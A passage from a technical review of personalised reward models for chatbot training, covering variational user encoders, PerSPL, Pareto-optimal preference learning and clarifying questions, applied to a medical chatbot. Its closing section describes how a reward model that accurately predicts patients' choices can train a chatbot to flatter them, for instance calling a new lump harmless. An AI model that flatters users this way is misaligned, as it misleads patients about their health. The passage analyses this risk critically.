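where q is the encoder's output and p is a standard bell curve. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective with z added. The second discourages the encoder from fitting each user too closely, and λ sets its strength.

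A new user answers two to eight comparisons from a fixed survey, and the encoder computes z without retraining. If the system drew z at random from its spread each time, the same user could get different scores for the same reply. The version of the method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) avoids this by setting the spread to zero during evaluation.

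In the main language experiment, Poddar and colleagues simulated two types of user, one who always chose the more helpful reply and one who always chose the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the base, a plain reward model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly and the personalised one 74.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The two-type test favoured the personalised model as much as possible, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both types agreed, and no single score can be right more than half the time when two equally large groups always disagree.

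In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) later showed that the method is fragile because the encoder can end up giving every user the same summary. That makes the second term of the objective zero, and the reward model can still predict many choices from the text alone. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone the same summary at every penalty strength they tried. The personalised model, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, then did no better than a plain one (57.0% against 57.1%).

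Any developer can easily repeat their diagnosis by reversing every label from one user, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes, and running the encoder again. If the summary stays the same, the encoder is ignoring the labels. Their remedy trains the encoder to give such opposite users opposite means, and it raised accuracy to 61.6%. With two types of user, it gained only about one point over a plain model. The older method gained almost nothing there, even at a setting where its encoder did respond to the labels, so a working encoder is not enough by itself to raise accuracy much.

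#### Results with real users

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, tested personalised reward models on real people as well as simulated ones. Their own method treats each user as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1$$

The method used only two shared functions for both groups of real users. Each new user therefore adds only one unknown number, so a dozen labels could plausibly be enough. The method also scores a large pool of unlabelled replies for each user and trains on those it scores with high confidence.

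That last step requires scores that are comparable between messages, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. A model trained this way could score the replies to one message 101 and 100 and the replies to another 1 and 0, so that the rejected reply to the first message appears far better than the chosen reply to the second. Xu and colleagues therefore penalise pairs whose average score is far from zero. For users in the training data, the unlabelled replies lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without this penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

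These are the results for users who were not in the training data:

| Dataset | Users | Labels per new user | Plain reward model | Variational method (2024) | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 59.6% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 61.9% | 81.0% |

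The variational method performed worse than the plain model on three of the four datasets, but the comparison is unfair. The variational method ran on GPT-2, while PerSPL and the plain model used features from a much stronger model with 8 billion parameters.

With real users, PerSPL gained 5.8 and 2.9 points over the plain model, far less than the 25 points in the 2024 simulation. Real people agree about many replies, so there is less to gain from knowing who is judging. Part of the gain may not come from personalisation, because the plain model's accuracy on the Reddit data varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly four points. The Reddit test also had only 20 new users, and the Chatbot Arena test had 19.

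A model that predicts each user's choices well can still produce unsteady behaviour. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scores had very different scales for different users. Suppose the question scores 0.5 points higher than the other reply for one user and 0.05 points higher for another. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, the chatbot asks the first user 99% of the time and the second only 62%, although it has learned the same preference for both. They replace each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer the reply to other replies, which always lies between 0 and 1. This helped in simulated robot tasks, but they didn't test it on a chatbot's conversations.

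Medical data present a further difficulty, because the annotators are usually physicians and the users are patients. Learning that a particular physician likes early diagnoses helps an assistant that drafts that physician's replies, but not a chatbot that talks to the public, because patients don't belong to either school of physicians. The developer would need labels from patients, and would then have to decide which of their preferences should count.

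### Keeping a policy for each hidden group

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method, Pareto-Optimal Preference Learning, keeps a set of reward functions or policies instead of summarising users. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other policy satisfies all the same labels and at least one more. They prove that, if labels contain no errors, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, so a search for such policies should find something suitable for every group. Unlike max-min training, which looks for one behaviour that every group can tolerate, this method can give each group its own.

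The selection procedure, which filters candidates using shuffled labels, doesn't require the developer to know who gave each label. To serve a new user, the developer collects a few of that user's choices and picks the candidate that best fits those choices. In the simplest experiment, the number of choices needed was 2% of the size of the training set.

As the earlier example of two questions showed, a separate spread of scores for each reply hides whether the same physicians like both. The missing information is a covariance. Suppose physicians score a question at the first turn as +1 or −1, and do the same for a question at the second turn, with half of them in favour each time. Each score has a variance of 1. For a conversation that contains both questions, the variance of the total is

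$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

If the same physicians like both questions, the covariance is 1 and the variance of the total is 4, because half of them give the conversation +2 and the rest give it −2. If the physicians who like one question dislike the other, the covariance is −1 and everyone's total is 0, so the variance is 0. A model that stores a separate spread for each reply includes the two variances but omits the covariance, which can only be estimated from labels that are linked to the same person.

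The covariance also makes personalisation from a few labels possible. Knowing whether a new user likes a question at the first turn helps a developer predict whether they will like one at the second, so the user does not have to label every kind of choice separately.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method in several settings:

- In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal through one of two doors, and each group of simulated annotators preferred a different door. The method found a policy for each group. The comparison method, which trained many policies in the usual way, found none for one of the groups.
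- In simulated robot-arm tasks, one group wanted slow, safe movements and the other wanted speed. The method generally found better policies for both groups than the comparison method did, and better compromises between them.
- On the trick prompts that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, the new method scored the harmful reply higher 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower (66.1% against 68.2%).

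The language result supports the central idea less strongly than the other results do. The test averaged the scores from the set of reward functions, so it didn't check whether the set contained a good function for each group. When the researchers used a cautious score, the 10th percentile of the set, the rate fell to 15.0%. A distributional reward model with a similar adjustment had a rate of 13.4% and slightly better accuracy on helpfulness. This is unsurprising because the theory predicts an advantage mainly over sequences of decisions, and this test judged single replies. Nobody appears to have tried the method on consultations, where the advantage should be greater.

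### Asking the user

A chatbot can't base its behaviour on information it doesn't have. The patient whose back hurts may not mention numbness, and no survey of preferences would reveal it, so the chatbot's reply has to include a question about it.

Asking can also dissolve the disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues, whose labels for clarifying questions depend on the final answers they lead to, give a first reply the score

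$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big]$$

where k is the number of annotators, y_i is the answer annotator i expected, and ŷ_i is the answer that annotator finally gets. Suppose ten physicians read a message about frequent headaches. Six have tension headaches in mind, three migraine, and one headaches caused by overusing painkillers. A reply that assumes tension headaches scores 0.6. A question about nausea, sensitivity to light and painkillers that leads to the right answer for nine of them scores 0.9. Physicians who would have chosen different direct answers can therefore all prefer the same question. If all ten had tension headaches in mind, the question and the direct answer would tie at 1, and the tie-breaking rule would favour the direct answer.

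The test set had 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. GPT-4 played users who each wanted one of those answers. If a clarifying question didn't help distinguish that answer from the others, the simulated user declined to reply and the attempt counted as a failure. As described earlier, labels based on final answers led to better results than a standard reward model, but the trained model was better at learning what to ask than when to ask.

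Patients will be harder to question than these simulated users, who knew the answer they wanted before the conversation began. A patient doesn't know which disease to steer the chatbot towards, may not notice an important symptom, and may misunderstand the question. The formula also gives every annotator equal weight, so a question that helps with nine minor conditions and misses one emergency would still score 0.9. A medical version would have to weight outcomes by severity.

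Herlihy and colleagues tried to improve how a model chooses between asking a clarifying question and answering, without retraining it. They used a language model to classify 600 requests to a chatbot, and found that more than 23% lacked something essential to a good answer. They compared two remedies in simulated conversations about films, gifts and plants. One was a fixed instruction to clarify when appropriate. The other used past conversations to learn which of several instructions to give the model at each point. Both made the conversations more useful when the request was vague, but made little difference when it was complete. The measure of usefulness penalised long replies, so a model couldn't raise its score by asking about everything.

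A developer should judge such a model by complete conversations, especially since automatic judges of single replies may favour direct answers over questions.

### Too few labels and wrong guesses

The fewer labels a user provides, the more often the system will misjudge that user. In the small experiment described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices, which is what would happen if each picked the reply they really preferred 80% of the time. At that rate, a system that relied on one label per user would misclassify 20% of users. Using the majority of three labels would reduce this to 10%, and the majority of five to about 6%, provided that every label concerns the same preference.

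More labels help little if the model is crude. When Xu and colleagues increased the labels per new user from 10 to 50 on HelpSteer2, accuracy across all users rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Choosing the comparisons well may matter more. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues selected the comparisons that would reveal most about the user and needed about half as many to reach the same performance.

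Their method was also robust to some careless answers. It still beat earlier methods when they reversed 25% of a new user's labels. When they reversed half, which leaves no information, it did about as well as a plain model. Falling back to average behaviour is sensible for an unknown user, but it brings back the inconsistency if the average preference is close to a tie. A medical chatbot therefore needs a fixed default for patients it knows nothing about.

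Guessing from a user's history is less reliable than it may seem. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from a dataset that lists what each user wanted from the answer. Each question has one reply that meets the user's criteria and one that deliberately avoids them. The best model chose correctly up to 75.9% of the time without seeing anything about the user. This is well above chance, partly because most people would want some of the same things. Human raters also found the replies that avoided the criteria somewhat less helpful in general.

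When Ma and colleagues gave models the user's past questions, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the history into a short list of likely criteria. With the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect, so in terms of the earlier bound, most of the error came from guessing the condition rather than applying it. Applying the criteria was unusually easy here because the same model had written both replies to fit or avoid them. Still, it is plausible that a medical chatbot should write down what it believes about the patient and check anything important by asking.

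A hidden guess about what the user wants can also bring back strategy inconsistency. If the chatbot infers from a patient's spelling or vocabulary that they want quick answers, patients with the same symptoms will get different consultations depending on how they write. A tester would see the chatbot changing strategy because of an irrelevant cue, even if the developer intended this as personalisation.

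### When preference should not decide

All the personalised reward models above are evaluated on how well they predict what a user will choose. A patient who dislikes bad news may reliably choose the reply that calls a new lump harmless, and a model that predicts this choice will do well on the evaluation. The more accurately it predicts the patient's choices, the better a chatbot trained with it can flatter the patient. The patient may then rarely see a less reassuring reply, so if later training uses labels from those conversations, the developer gets little evidence that such a reply would have been better.

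The experiments contain milder versions of this problem. One of Poddar and colleagues' simulated users chooses the more helpful reply however dishonest it is, so a model that satisfied this user perfectly would sometimes be less honest with them. Similarly, a reward model trained only on labels from the annotators who judged helpfulness in HH-RLHF favoured the harmful reply on about half of the trick prompts. A method that accurately recovered these annotators' preferences would also recover that tendency, and could apply it to any new user whose few labels looked similar.

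The developer of a medical chatbot should first separate decisions that depend on facts from those that depend on taste. Whether to send someone to an emergency department depends on facts. Suppose physicians judge that missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If p is the probability of an emergency, the chatbot should recommend a visit whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. A patient's dislike of hospitals doesn't change p, so the chatbot should still recommend the visit, though the patient can refuse to go.

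Within those limits, many choices can depend on the patient's preference. Among patients with a vague, long-standing complaint and no red flags, some may want to hear a provisional diagnosis early, while others may prefer to answer all the questions first. If both approaches are equally accurate, the chatbot can follow the patient's choice. Asking the patient directly is more reliable than inferring that choice from a few labels.

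The developer can check the boundary by running the same case with many different user profiles. For a patient with red flags, the chatbot should give the same advice every time. For the chronic complaint, its strategy may differ between profiles but should stay the same across repeated conversations with the same profile.
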